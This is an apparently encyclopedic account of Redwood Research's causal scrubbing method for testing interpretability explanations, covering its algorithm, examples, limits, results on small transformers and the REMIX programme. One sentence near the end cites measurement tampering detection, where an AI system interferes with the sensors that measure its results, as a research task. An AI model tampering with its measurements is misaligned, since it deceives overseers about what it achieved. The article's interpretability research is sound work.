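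According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, interpretability researchers had mostly invented new tests for each project. To judge a result, people had to understand both the behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth, then rely on their own judgement. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property the program should have and a tool checks it automatically on many inputs. A standard test would make it easier for larger teams to study larger models. Researchers could also run it after every change to a hypothesis, instead of only at the end.

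Shlegeris later wrote in a comment on the post that the method's core contribution was to give a single number for a whole explanation. He saw no way to get that number without making all the permitted replacements at once, which is why the algorithm is more complicated than an ordinary ablation.

Redwood also had uses in mind where nobody would read the explanations, such as relaxed adversarial training. A mechanical procedure could evaluate arguments about a model's internals even if no person understood them, and Redwood thought an improved version of causal scrubbing might be able to do this.

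### Two graphs and a correspondence

The researcher first chooses a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each input x. The quantity to explain is the average of f over D, written E[f(x)]. Usually f is the model's loss. Each input then includes the correct answer, and f runs the model and scores its prediction.

A hypothesis h then has three parts, h = (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. G must give the same output as f on every input in D.
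- I is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes are usually simple features of the input, such as "the first number exceeds 3".
- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G. It has to preserve arrows: if u feeds into v in I, then c(u) must feed into c(v) in G. It also pairs input with input and output with output.

A researcher who pairs a feature u with a node c(u) claims that the activation at c(u) represents u. The researcher also claims that any node of G with no partner in I is unimportant for the behaviour. The interpretation can give the wrong answer on some inputs, in which case the researcher is claiming that the model should get those inputs wrong too.

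The test assumes only that if two inputs have the same value of u, their activations at c(u) are interchangeable. The correspondence does not specify how an activation encodes a feature, so the researcher does not have to decode the activations. However, interchangeability is a weaker claim than the one the researcher usually has in mind.

Researchers may also rewrite G in any way that preserves its output on every input. If a head does two jobs, they can make two copies of its node and pair each with a different feature. If they have a formula φ(x) that predicts a component's output, they can split the output into φ(x) and a remainder, and claim that only φ(x) matters. These rewrites make the method flexible, but Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described them as one of its biggest theoretical problems in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier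 draft of the posts.

### Working from output to input

The algorithm runs the model in pieces, starting at the output and asking at each node where its inputs should come from:

1. Draw an input x at random from the dataset. This is the first reference input, and the output is the first node to compute.
2. Look at the nodes of G that feed into the current node. For each one that the hypothesis treats as important, draw another input that has the same value of the claimed feature as the reference input. This becomes the reference for that node, and the algorithm repeats step 2 there.
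3. For the feeding nodes that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, draw any input at all and use their activations on it.
4. Compute the current node from the activations collected in this way, and pass the result on towards the output.

Each branch ends when it reaches an input node, which simply returns its reference input. The algorithm repeats the whole procedure many times and averages the results to estimate the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed(h, D). If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should do no harm, so

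E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(x)].

Redwood compared averages instead of checking that the output stays the same on every input. Chan and colleagues explained that some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and that a stricter comparison would require researchers to explain the noise too.

In step 3, all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. Otherwise, the result would depend on how the researcher drew G. A layer of twelve unimportant heads would get one random input if drawn as one node, but twelve if drawn separately.

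The draft also describes the procedure in another way. The researcher gives every path from the input to the output its own copy of the input, so that G becomes a tree. The copies can then differ, as long as each node of I receives each combination of feature values as often as it would in ordinary runs. Within this limit, causal scrubbing makes the copies as random as possible by drawing them from the maximum-entropy distribution.

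### The example with two numbers

Redwood Research illustrated the algorithm with a small model whose inputs are three numbers and a label, true or false. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their results into a prediction. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D checks whether either number does. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are unimportant.

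Two of the inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both labeled true. Since 5 and 8 both exceed 3, the algorithm may replace A's output on the first input with its output on the second. It may not do the same for B alone, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. It may replace D's output, because each input has at least one number above 3 among its first two. If the hypothesis had been that D checks whether both of the first two numbers exceed 3, replacing D's output would not be allowed.

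A full run makes many such replacements at once. The table shows one replacement that starts from (5, 6, 7). The other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Component | What the new input must preserve | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) |
| B | The second number does not exceed 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 9) |
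| C | Nothing | (1, 2, 5) |

Under the hypothesis, only the first number matters to A, so the algorithm keeps the 9 and takes the other two numbers from a random input. A might then run on (9, 4, 0). For B, the algorithm keeps only the 3, so B might run on (7, 3, 1). D then combines A's output on (9, 4, 0), B's on (7, 3, 1) and C's on (1, 2, 5), and the algorithm compares D's prediction with the original input's label, true. If the hypothesis is correct, A still signals a large number, and D should still predict true.

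A and B both have to match (8, 0, 4), the input drawn for D. If the algorithm drew their inputs without a shared reference, it could draw small numbers for both. D would then correctly predict false, and a correct hypothesis would look wrong.

To see how the test catches a mistake, suppose that the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the label is true whenever either of the first two exceeds 3, and the model always predicts it correctly. If a researcher claims that only the first number matters, the algorithm gives B a random input. When the first number exceeds 3, which happens 60% of the time, the model still answers correctly. In the other 40% of cases, the answer depends on B, and a random second number gives the same result as the real one only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to about 81%, which shows that the hypothesis has left something out.

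### The case for resampling

Before choosing a type of ablation, researchers have to decide what they mean when they call a component unimportant. Redwood Research proposed that the model may depend on the component's output having its usual range of values, but that the value on a particular input carries no information relevant to the behaviour. Resampling tests exactly this, because it replaces the output with a typical value unrelated to the current input. This meaning is weaker than saying the model never uses the output, which would be false of almost any model, since replacing the output with an enormous number would wreck it.

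Redwood made three objections to replacing outputs with zero or an average. The first is that the model may never have encountered these values. Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 equally often and a later component squares the result. The sign makes no difference, and resampling shows this because the square is still 1. But the average output is 0, so mean ablation gives a square of 0, which never occurs in an ordinary run.

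The second objection is that such values can affect performance in unpredictable ways. In Redwood's example, a model that predicts a quantity happens to give larger answers when one component is set to its average. Mean ablation then makes the predictions worse on data where the model usually guesses too high, and better on data where it usually guesses too low. The component would seem helpful in the first case and harmful in the second, even if it carried no useful information.

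The third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation. Redwood imagined a model that normally relies on components M1 and M2 but has learned from dropout to use M3 when M2 is missing. If a researcher sets M2's output to zero, M3 takes over and M2 appears unimportant. If the researcher instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input, the model uses the misleading output and performs much worse.

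Resampling can still put a model in an unfamiliar state. Each activation comes from a real run, but there may be no single input that produces the whole combination. In the two-number example, D receives outputs that A, B and C computed from three different inputs. A correct hypothesis about how the model works on ordinary inputs can therefore score badly because the model handles unfamiliar combinations poorly.

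### Claims that the method cannot check

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every capitalised word is a name and every name is capitalised, the hypotheses "this head detects names" and "this head detects capitals" allow the same replacements and get the same score. When the features only usually occur together, confusing them lowers the score only slightly.

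The method also requires exact matches, which is awkward for features that vary continuously. If a component tracks the proportion of opening brackets in a string, a string with 50% should be a reasonable substitute for one with 51%, but the algorithm will not swap them. Redwood Research considered this inconsistent, because it required exact replacements but was willing to accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. It had experimented with a version that allows some replacements more often than others, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

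Rare features cause a related problem. Redwood gave the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, and a particular last name at three other positions. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the algorithm can only replace each activation with an identical one from the same text, and the claim passes without being tested. Researchers would need a way to produce more texts with the same feature.

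A hypothesis can score well on causal scrubbing by claiming too much. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) considers an interpretation in which every node passes on the whole input. This interpretation explains nothing, but it always gets a perfect score because it permits no real replacements.

Less extreme overclaims can pass too. Suppose the two-number model ignores B and answers true only when the first number exceeds 3. On random digits it is right 76% of the time. If a researcher wrongly claims that it checks both numbers, causal scrubbing again gives 76%, because swapping inputs with the same label leaves the proportion of correct answers unchanged. The score therefore does not show that B is useless. In its automated searches for explanations, Redwood experimented with penalising larger ones, which would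 discourage such claims.

An incomplete hypothesis can also score well. One that scrubs away GPT-2 small's negative name movers, for instance, can do so despite its other omissions. Scrubbing can also reduce harmful noise. If two noise terms each have a variance of 1 and always move together, their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis allows scrubbing to draw them from separate inputs, the variance falls to 2, and the scrubbed model may perform better than the original.

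One of Redwood's counterexamples is a game in which a model guesses the last bit of a number's hash. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can always answer "I don't know" for 0 points. It cannot compute hashes, so it guesses in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, its overall average is 0.25.

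A researcher now claims, falsely, that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. When the algorithm scrubs a hard question whose answer is 1, it looks for replacement inputs on which the model should output 1 under this hypothesis. About half are hard questions, on which the model declines to answer, and half are easy questions on which it guesses 1. The scrubbed model therefore answers half of the hard questions correctly and none incorrectly, averaging 5 points on them. It averages 0.25 on the easy questions, so its overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the real model's score. The correct answers come from the hypothesis, which the algorithm used to select the replacements.

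A result so far above the model's own performance would look suspicious, but a smaller false gain could cancel out a real omission. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings were known. It found that the method could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but also had limitations.

A more practical limit is the amount of computation required. The algorithm computes an important node separately for every path from that node to the output. In a transformer, a component can read from every earlier layer. If a hypothesis has one important node in each of n layers, and each feeds into all the later ones, there are 2ⁿ paths from the input to the output, or 1,024 for ten nodes and more than a million for twenty. In reply to a reader's question, Redwood confirmed that the computation could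 grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and said it had made several attempts to fix this.

### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood doubted that any efficient test could reject every false explanation. It saw explanations of neural networks as open to revision, because an argument might look convincing until someone pointed out a fact it had ignored. ARC took the same view in its work on heuristic explanations, and much of Redwood's thinking on this problem came from ARC.

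The proposed remedy was to let an adversary refine the hypothesis. The adversary looks for structure the researcher left out, adds it, and reruns the test. The algorithm may then make a replacement only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's allow it. A good hypothesis should get about the same score whatever the adversary adds.

In the hash game, the adversary could require the algorithm to replace each question, easy or hard, only with one of the same difficulty. The scrubbed model would then decline to answer every hard question, and its average would fall from 2.6 to the real average of 0.25. Similarly, an adversary could add the negative name movers to a hypothesis that omits them, to show how much omitting them had raised the score.

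This procedure had a serious gap because the adversary might want to rewrite G in a way that did not fit the researcher's version, and there was no general method for combining the two. ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it. Redwood also had no good way to reward more specific explanations, and expected the process to produce explanations too complicated for people to understand by default.

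### Causal tracing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing resembles earlier methods that replace activations, such as causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 stores facts. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model with random noise and then restore parts of it to see which ones bring the behaviour back. Causal tracing aims to find an important path through the model, whereas causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about the whole model by disrupting everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Redwood Research also objected to noise because, like zero ablation, it can produce activations the model would not normally produce, and because it may have almost no effect on activations much larger than the noise.

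Causal abstraction is closer to causal scrubbing. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version in 2020, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed its theory over the next two years. Both methods compare a network with a simpler model of what the network computes, and both swap activations between inputs. But causal abstraction makes the same swap in the network and the simpler model, then checks whether their outputs agree.

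In the two-number example, (2, 1, 7) should give the answer false. If a researcher replaces A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), the interpretation gives true, and the network should too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because 2 and 8 are on opposite sides of 3. For the model that ignores B, replacing B's output on (2, 1, 7) with its output on (0, 9, 1) makes the interpretation give true, but the network still answers false. Causal abstraction therefore detects an error that causal scrubbing misses.

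A reader suggested that Redwood add tests in which the model's behaviour should change. Redwood thought this might be a good idea, but worried that the swaps in these tests could put the model in a state so unusual that a correct hypothesis would fail.

Another reader of the December post thought that causal scrubbing was very similar to the Stanford work, and someone replied that the problem was related but the algorithm was "pretty different". Erik Jenner, who was developing his own method, argued that both approaches put the same basic idea into practice but differed in four ways. The Stanford method required the network and the interpretation to have the same kind of output, measured errors differently, allowed swaps that change the output, and apparently made only one swap at a time. Another commenter said that *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), a new paper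 from Geiger's group, had removed all of these differences except the swaps that change the output.

Jenner later decided that he had underestimated the effect of giving every path its own copy of the input. Suppose B feeds into both C and D, and C also feeds into D. In an ordinary run with swapped activations, C and D receive the same value of B. Causal scrubbing can give C the value of B from one input and D the value from another, so it can expose some mistakes that swaps on the original graph would miss.

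Jenner and two colleagues concluded that each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects, though they expected similar results in many practical cases. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also co-wrote the causal scrubbing posts. Jenner thought that many of the differences between the methods were historical accidents. Researchers could, for instance, combine separate copies of the input with swaps that should change the output.

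The Stanford group still saw an important difference. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) included causal scrubbing in their general theory but classified it as a form of ablation. They pointed out that the method uses the interpretation only to choose replacement inputs and never changes a value inside the interpretation to see the effect. A good score is therefore evidence that the permitted replacements do little harm on average, but the network may still reach its answers differently from the interpretation, as the model that ignores B does.

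## What causal scrubbing found and what its scores mean

In December 2022, Redwood published posts applying causal scrubbing to explanations of two small transformers, one that checks brackets and one that predicts text. A Redwood researcher later ran it on the indirect object circuit. All three explanations were incomplete, but it was much harder to say how incomplete, and Redwood's view of this changed within a few months.

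### Loss recovered

For the two small models, the score was the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_baseline − L_model) × 100%.

Here L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after scrubbing, and L_baseline is its loss without the relevant information. If L_model is 2 and L_baseline is 4, a scrubbed loss of 2.5 gives a score of 75%. The score is not really a fraction of anything, since a scrubbed loss of 1.9 would give 105% and one of 4.2 would give −10%.

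The score also depends heavily on the baseline. For the bracket model, Redwood shuffled the model's answers among the inputs. This is worse than guessing sensibly, because a confident model with shuffled answers is often confidently wrong. Redwood preferred this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model gives the answers it does, and a hypothesis that the answers are unrelated to the inputs then scores 0%. For the text model, the baseline removed the information from only two attention heads, so a score of 80% means different things in the two experiments.

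### The bracket checker

The bracket model has three layers with two attention heads each. Redwood trained it to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. It was right on 99.99% of random strings. Redwood had already studied it by other methods and had a detailed idea of how it worked.

A string of brackets is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The depth test requires that, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. For example, "())(()" has three of each, so it passes the count test, but it fails the depth test because its last three characters, "(()", include two opening brackets and only one closing bracket.

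The model seems to use proportions instead of counts. If pᵢ is the proportion of brackets from position i to the end that are opening brackets, the count test is p₁ = ½ and the depth test is pᵢ ≤ ½ for every i. Redwood thought head 0.0 calculates these proportions by spreading its attention roughly evenly over the brackets from its own position onwards. The MLP layers turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the depth test.

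Redwood first tested only the roles of the last three heads and recovered 88% of the loss. Plots of the heads' outputs suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. Redwood noted that it would not have found the mistake from the 88% score alone, since strings that pass one version of the test usually pass the other.

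Redwood Research then made the hypothesis more specific:

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same roles, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The added claim was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only the first bracket's position, where they get the bracket's identity and the overall proportion from head 0.0. As a check, Redwood gave head 0.0 a random string in this part of the model. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, so most of it did not depend on being right about head 0.0.

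Redwood added the claim that head 2.1 combines a separate depth test at each position. Causal scrubbing can then take each position's activation from a different string, as long as that string gives the same depth-test result at that position. This is a severe test because head 2.1 signals that a string is unbalanced if it finds a problem at any position. If 2% of the replacements carried a misleading sign of imbalance, a string of 40 brackets would have a 55% chance of receiving at least one. A small error in describing the feature can therefore lower the score substantially. Redwood's first attempt scored 77%, which it raised to 84% by accounting for how head 0.0 also attends somewhat to earlier brackets.

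With all the claims combined, the scrubbed model used activations from up to 51 different strings at once. Its loss was 1.22, about the sum of the losses from the two more specific hypotheses (0.53 and 0.68).

On Redwood's scale, the full explanation recovered 72% of the loss, less than a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance. Because 26% of the strings were balanced, this program would have a loss of 0.573 and recover 87%.

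One of the researchers acknowledged in a comment that the post should have included this comparison, but thought the explanation was still meaningful. Scrubbing leaves the model very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and he expected that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support him, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Tao Lin, who had written the software for the project, replied that nobody else could be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess without a very extensive justification.

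### Induction heads

The second model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood picked out two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, that behave like induction heads. It tested them on web text, at the kinds of tokens after which induction often helps. It did not check whether induction gave the right answer each time, because it also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction.

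The intact model's loss on this data was 0.160. When Redwood replaced the two heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 difference.

On the standard account, induction heads find their target using information left by a previous token head, as in GPT-2 small. Redwood's example was the name "Dursley", which the model reads as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, the induction head finds the earlier "ley" and raises the score for "ley" as the next token.

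According to this account, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, here the second "urs". Its key at "ley" should depend only on what the previous token head copied from "urs", and its value only on the token "ley". Redwood tested each of these three claims separately by taking everything else that feeds into that input from an unrelated text, then tested all three together. The combined score was 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

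Redwood then amended the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of these heads and scrubs the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
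| Adds exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first amendment recognised that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have probably adapted to it. Redwood therefore let the induction heads use what the first-layer heads copy from the current token or, for keys, the preceding one. It still took the amount of attention from unrelated text, so the hypothesis excluded any useful variation in the first-layer heads' attention from one sentence to another.

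Next, Redwood let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do when "Dursley" appears again. It may also be more likely to copy some tokens than others. Using these three positions for both queries and keys was the smallest change that gave nearly all of the benefit.

The remaining problem came mainly from three first-layer heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) that often attend to every copy of the current token. For instance, at the second mention of "Democratic", such a head may split its attention between both mentions. The position of the earlier copy varies between texts, so attention taken from another text mostly falls on the wrong positions. Leaving these heads and the previous token head unscrubbed raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then specified very little about what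 they do.

Redwood found a more specific version by noticing that it makes no difference which copy these three heads attend to. First-layer heads copy information only about the tokens themselves, so attending to two copies of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending only to the current one. Redwood split each head's output into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and the difference between that and the actual output. Keeping the first part and scrubbing the second gave 86%.

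In an appendix, Redwood raised this score to 89% with a rough rule for when the previous token head behaves unusually. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The rule covers certain quotation marks, the words "a", "an" and "to", and full stops. Redwood called the rule clearly somewhat wrong, since these cases don't all have the same effect.

Shlegeris later wrote that the results showed induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". The evidence supports this for the two heads Redwood tested. The claim about values was nearly right from the start, so these heads seem to copy the token they attend to. But where they attend depends on much more than whether one token matches another.

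This probably did not surprise specialists. Earlier work had suggested that induction heads can match several tokens. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind a well-known paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the score, they were roughly right. The standard account was a simplification, and the experiment measured how much it left out in one small model. The score also covers anything useful the two heads do on the selected tokens besides induction, so a score of 35% does not mean that they perform induction only 35% of the time.

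### The indirect object circuit

One of the researchers who found the indirect object circuit later ran two causal scrubbing tests on it and reported the results in a comment on the team's post about lessons from the project. The score was the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the intact model's logit difference. Both tests kept the circuit's attention heads, divided by position and by query, key and value.

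The first test allowed every MLP layer along the circuit's paths to work normally. This was the fairer test of the original claim, because the team had not tried to explain the MLP layers. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The second test limited the name movers' keys and values to information from the first MLP layer at the two names, and kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. In this test, the model kept 22% of the original difference, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

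The averages hide many failures because the spreads are so large. If the results followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name higher about 19% of the time in the first test and 37% in the second. The intact model makes this mistake less than 1% of the time.

The same circuit had scored 87% with mean ablation, which did not test the connections between heads. Causal scrubbing restricted the heads to the proposed connections. The lower scores are therefore evidence that the proposed connections leave out a good deal, even if the circuit includes most of the important heads. Part of the drop could come from the change in ablation method, and these two tests cannot separate the causes.

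### What a low score means

In early 2023, one of causal scrubbing's authors commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean", he wrote. When the first results came in the previous November, he had thought the explanations were seriously incomplete. He now considered it plausible that they were good enough for alignment work, and also plausible that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

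Two explanations with the same score can differ greatly. If both recover 70% of the loss, one might describe the right mechanism but get small details wrong, making every prediction slightly worse. It could still be a good general account of the model. The other might be exactly right for 70% of inputs and not cover the rest, so it could be worthless to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, which may occur only in the inputs it leaves out.

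Combining many steps also lowers the score. If an explanation had five steps and each kept 93% of what reached it, the whole would keep about 70%. A safety argument that depends on all five steps would then have a large gap, even if a researcher could reasonably call each one nearly right.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the method when it came out but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. The induction results show why that concern is reasonable. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 do look back to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, yet the standard account of them scored 35%. The score measures how much of the heads' contribution the explanation accounts for, so researchers can find a real mechanism and still leave most of that contribution unexplained. Someone who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that the standard account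 had found nothing.

In a later review of the post, Shlegeris took the low scores more seriously. He still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of its kind. He suspected that one reason few people had adopted causal scrubbing was that it made their explanations look bad, and he thought the explanations were in fact bad. He also thought no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

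A reply to Shlegeris's review listed explanations of toy models that had done well. The commenter had written his own version of the test and found that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) "held up quite well". Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper. These cases show that the method does not give every explanation a low score, but they do not rebut Shlegeris's point about larger models. Even the explanation of the tiny bracket checker scored only 72%.

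### How a high score can mislead

An explanation can also score well because its errors cancel out in an average, such as the average logit difference. Scheurer and colleagues built examples in which scrubbing under a false hypothesis made the model better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average unchanged.

In the comments on Scheurer and colleagues' post, one of them agreed that judging a hypothesis by its worst experiment instead of the average would catch these examples, but he thought the worst result would probably give less information about how wrong a hypothesis was. Another commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, as well as measuring the loss. This would also catch the cancellation, but Redwood had decided against this kind of stricter comparison.

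Redwood's own bracket experiments produced one gain in score that the researchers judged illegitimate. Their first attempt at describing head 2.1's inputs recovered 77% of the loss. When they divided the input at each position into several parts and drew each part from a different string, the score rose to 84%. This more specific hypothesis allowed more replacements, so it should normally have scored lower. Redwood concluded that mixing the strings had diluted the misleading hints of imbalance. The gain was as large as the one from correctly describing head 0.0's attention, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by score alone.

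### Judging explanations by what they can do

The author who had lost confidence in the numbers proposed testing explanations on practical tasks. Researchers could test whether an explanation helps them construct inputs that fool the model, or distinguish between different mechanisms the model uses to reach the same answer. They could still search for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores, but would judge the project by its success on the task. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by the quality of their answers.

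In his later review, Shlegeris went further and recommended dropping measures of faithfulness in favour of such tasks. One of his examples was measurement tampering detection, which is determining whether an AI system has achieved a good result or only interfered with the sensors that measure it. Another was weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and researchers try to get the model to perform better than the supervisor could teach it to. Researchers can check the results of both tasks without first agreeing on what counts as an explanation.

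Testing an explanation on a practical task avoids the question of what 72% means. But success is good evidence for the explanation only if people without it do worse, and even then the task may require only part of it. For both reasons, the sentences that fooled GPT-2 small by repeating the recipient's name were weak evidence for the list of heads.

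## REMIX, the research programme of winter 2022 to 2023

The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX, was a month-long programme in Berkeley, open to people who had never done interpretability research. Redwood planned for participants to work in small groups, with each group explaining how a language model carries out some behaviour and testing its explanation with causal scrubbing. Redwood had trained newcomers before but had not asked them to produce research.

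### The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp

The earlier programme, MLAB, was a three-week course that Redwood organised with Lightcone, the Berkeley group behind the web forum LessWrong. By one count, about 40 people attended the first course, in December 2021. Redwood's call for applications to the second, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*, lists 28 participants for the first and dates it to January. The larger number may include teachers and organisers, and a three-week course that began in December could have run into January.

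Redwood wanted to teach machine learning to people interested in alignment, focusing on the skills it thought most useful for alignment research. It also recommended the course to people who planned to do theoretical work. By the spring of 2022, several of the first participants were working full-time on alignment. Redwood planned the second course for that August, with about 40 places, and offered to pay for housing, travel and food.

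Participants worked in pairs through prepared exercises. When Redwood asked those on the second course how likely they were to recommend a future course to a friend or colleague, they gave an average of 9.2 out of 10. This rating doesn't measure how much they learned or what they did afterwards.

The exercises in a course like this have known answers, so a teacher can quickly spot a student's mistakes. Mistakes would be harder to spot in REMIX, because beginners would be producing many answers at once and nobody would know which were right.

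### Why the plan needed a common test

Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) announced the programme on 27 October in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. They wrote that a major obstacle to dividing interpretability research among many people had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence, without which they would have expected unreliable results. Causal scrubbing made the plan seem feasible to them. Participants could explore a model however they liked, but Redwood intended to require causal scrubbing for any serious result they submitted for internal review.

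Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged that the method could only reject explanations, not confirm them. They still expected it to make reviewing much more efficient. As a hypothetical example, if the groups produced 40 explanations, half of them right, and the test rejected 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, reviewers would have 22 left to read, consisting of 18 of the 20 right ones and 4 wrong ones.

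In this example an explanation either passes or fails, but causal scrubbing gives a score, and Redwood had no agreed pass mark. Redwood's own full explanation of the bracket checker would have failed at a pass mark of 75%. A group could use the score to check whether a revision had improved its explanation, but a reviewer couldn't use it to judge which of two groups had better understood the behaviour it was studying.

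### What Redwood hoped to learn

Redwood had detailed findings about how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, but it did not know how often they would apply to other tasks or models. More examples would help answer this, show how good the existing techniques were, and help Redwood build tools to support or automate the work. Nadeau and colleagues thought studying each behaviour might also lead to a surprise, like the discovery that GPT-2 small passes along the position of a name as well as the name itself.

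The organisers expected most groups to study the same model, probably GPT-2 small, and considered setting up a wiki where participants could record what they had noticed about its parts. If one group had established that a certain attention head was an induction head, another group studying the same head could build on that finding.

Redwood also wanted to find potential hires among participants who did valuable research, and to practise running large collaborations in case alignment ever required a huge one.

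Shlegeris thought the research would probably justify the money and even the organisers' time, but he saw strong reasons for doubt, partly because large groups assembled in this way rarely make progress. The decision to go ahead therefore also depended on what he called "more boring, capacity-building considerations", meaning the training and the experience of running a large project.

Shlegeris also worried about which behaviours the participants would study. Redwood had chosen indirect object identification because it looked easy to explain. When its researchers looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found what seemed to be a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical of language models. He still found new examples of the easier kind useful, but thought their value might decline after about ten more. If 30 to 50 people worked in groups of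 three, REMIX alone would have 10 to 16 groups, enough to reach that point within a month.

### Places, pay and selection

Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of them for December, January or both. Participants had to stay for at least a month, and Redwood preferred longer stays. In replies to readers, the organisers said that they expected the largest group in January and that applicants would probably have to be available then. A few people would start earlier to try out the teaching materials.

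Redwood offered to pay participants for their time and cover their travel and housing. The announcement gave no rate, but Redwood promised to explain the payment before asking anyone to commit. It couldn't guarantee visas for people from abroad, though it was optimistic about students already at American universities.

Redwood extended the application deadline from 8 November to 13 November. Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests from Triplebyte, a company that assessed software engineers for employers, and then had an interview. They needed to know Python and linear algebra, and Redwood expected them, unlike applicants to MLAB, to be familiar with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. They did not need experience in interpretability. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done empirical research in any field, such as biology or economics, because the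 main work would be designing experiments and interpreting their results.

One reader with a junior software job complained that people in ordinary employment could not join programmes like this because their employers would not give them a month or two off. Another replied that several of his employers would have agreed to it. Students and people between jobs could more easily spend a month in Berkeley at short notice, which probably made the group younger and less experienced.

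Redwood's staff would direct the research by default, so participants did not need to bring a research plan. Redwood also looked for participants to act as team leaders, who would arrive early, learn the tools, and stay for about two months to advise the others. These leaders would therefore have had only a few weeks' more practice than the participants they advised.

### The training week and the software

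The first week was to follow the format of MLAB, with pairs working through prepared exercises:

| Day | Planned exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read the outputs of attention heads and to intervene on them |
| Tuesday | Reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Apply causal scrubbing to the induction heads in the same model |
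| Thursday | Reproduce some of the causal scrubbing results on the bracket checker |
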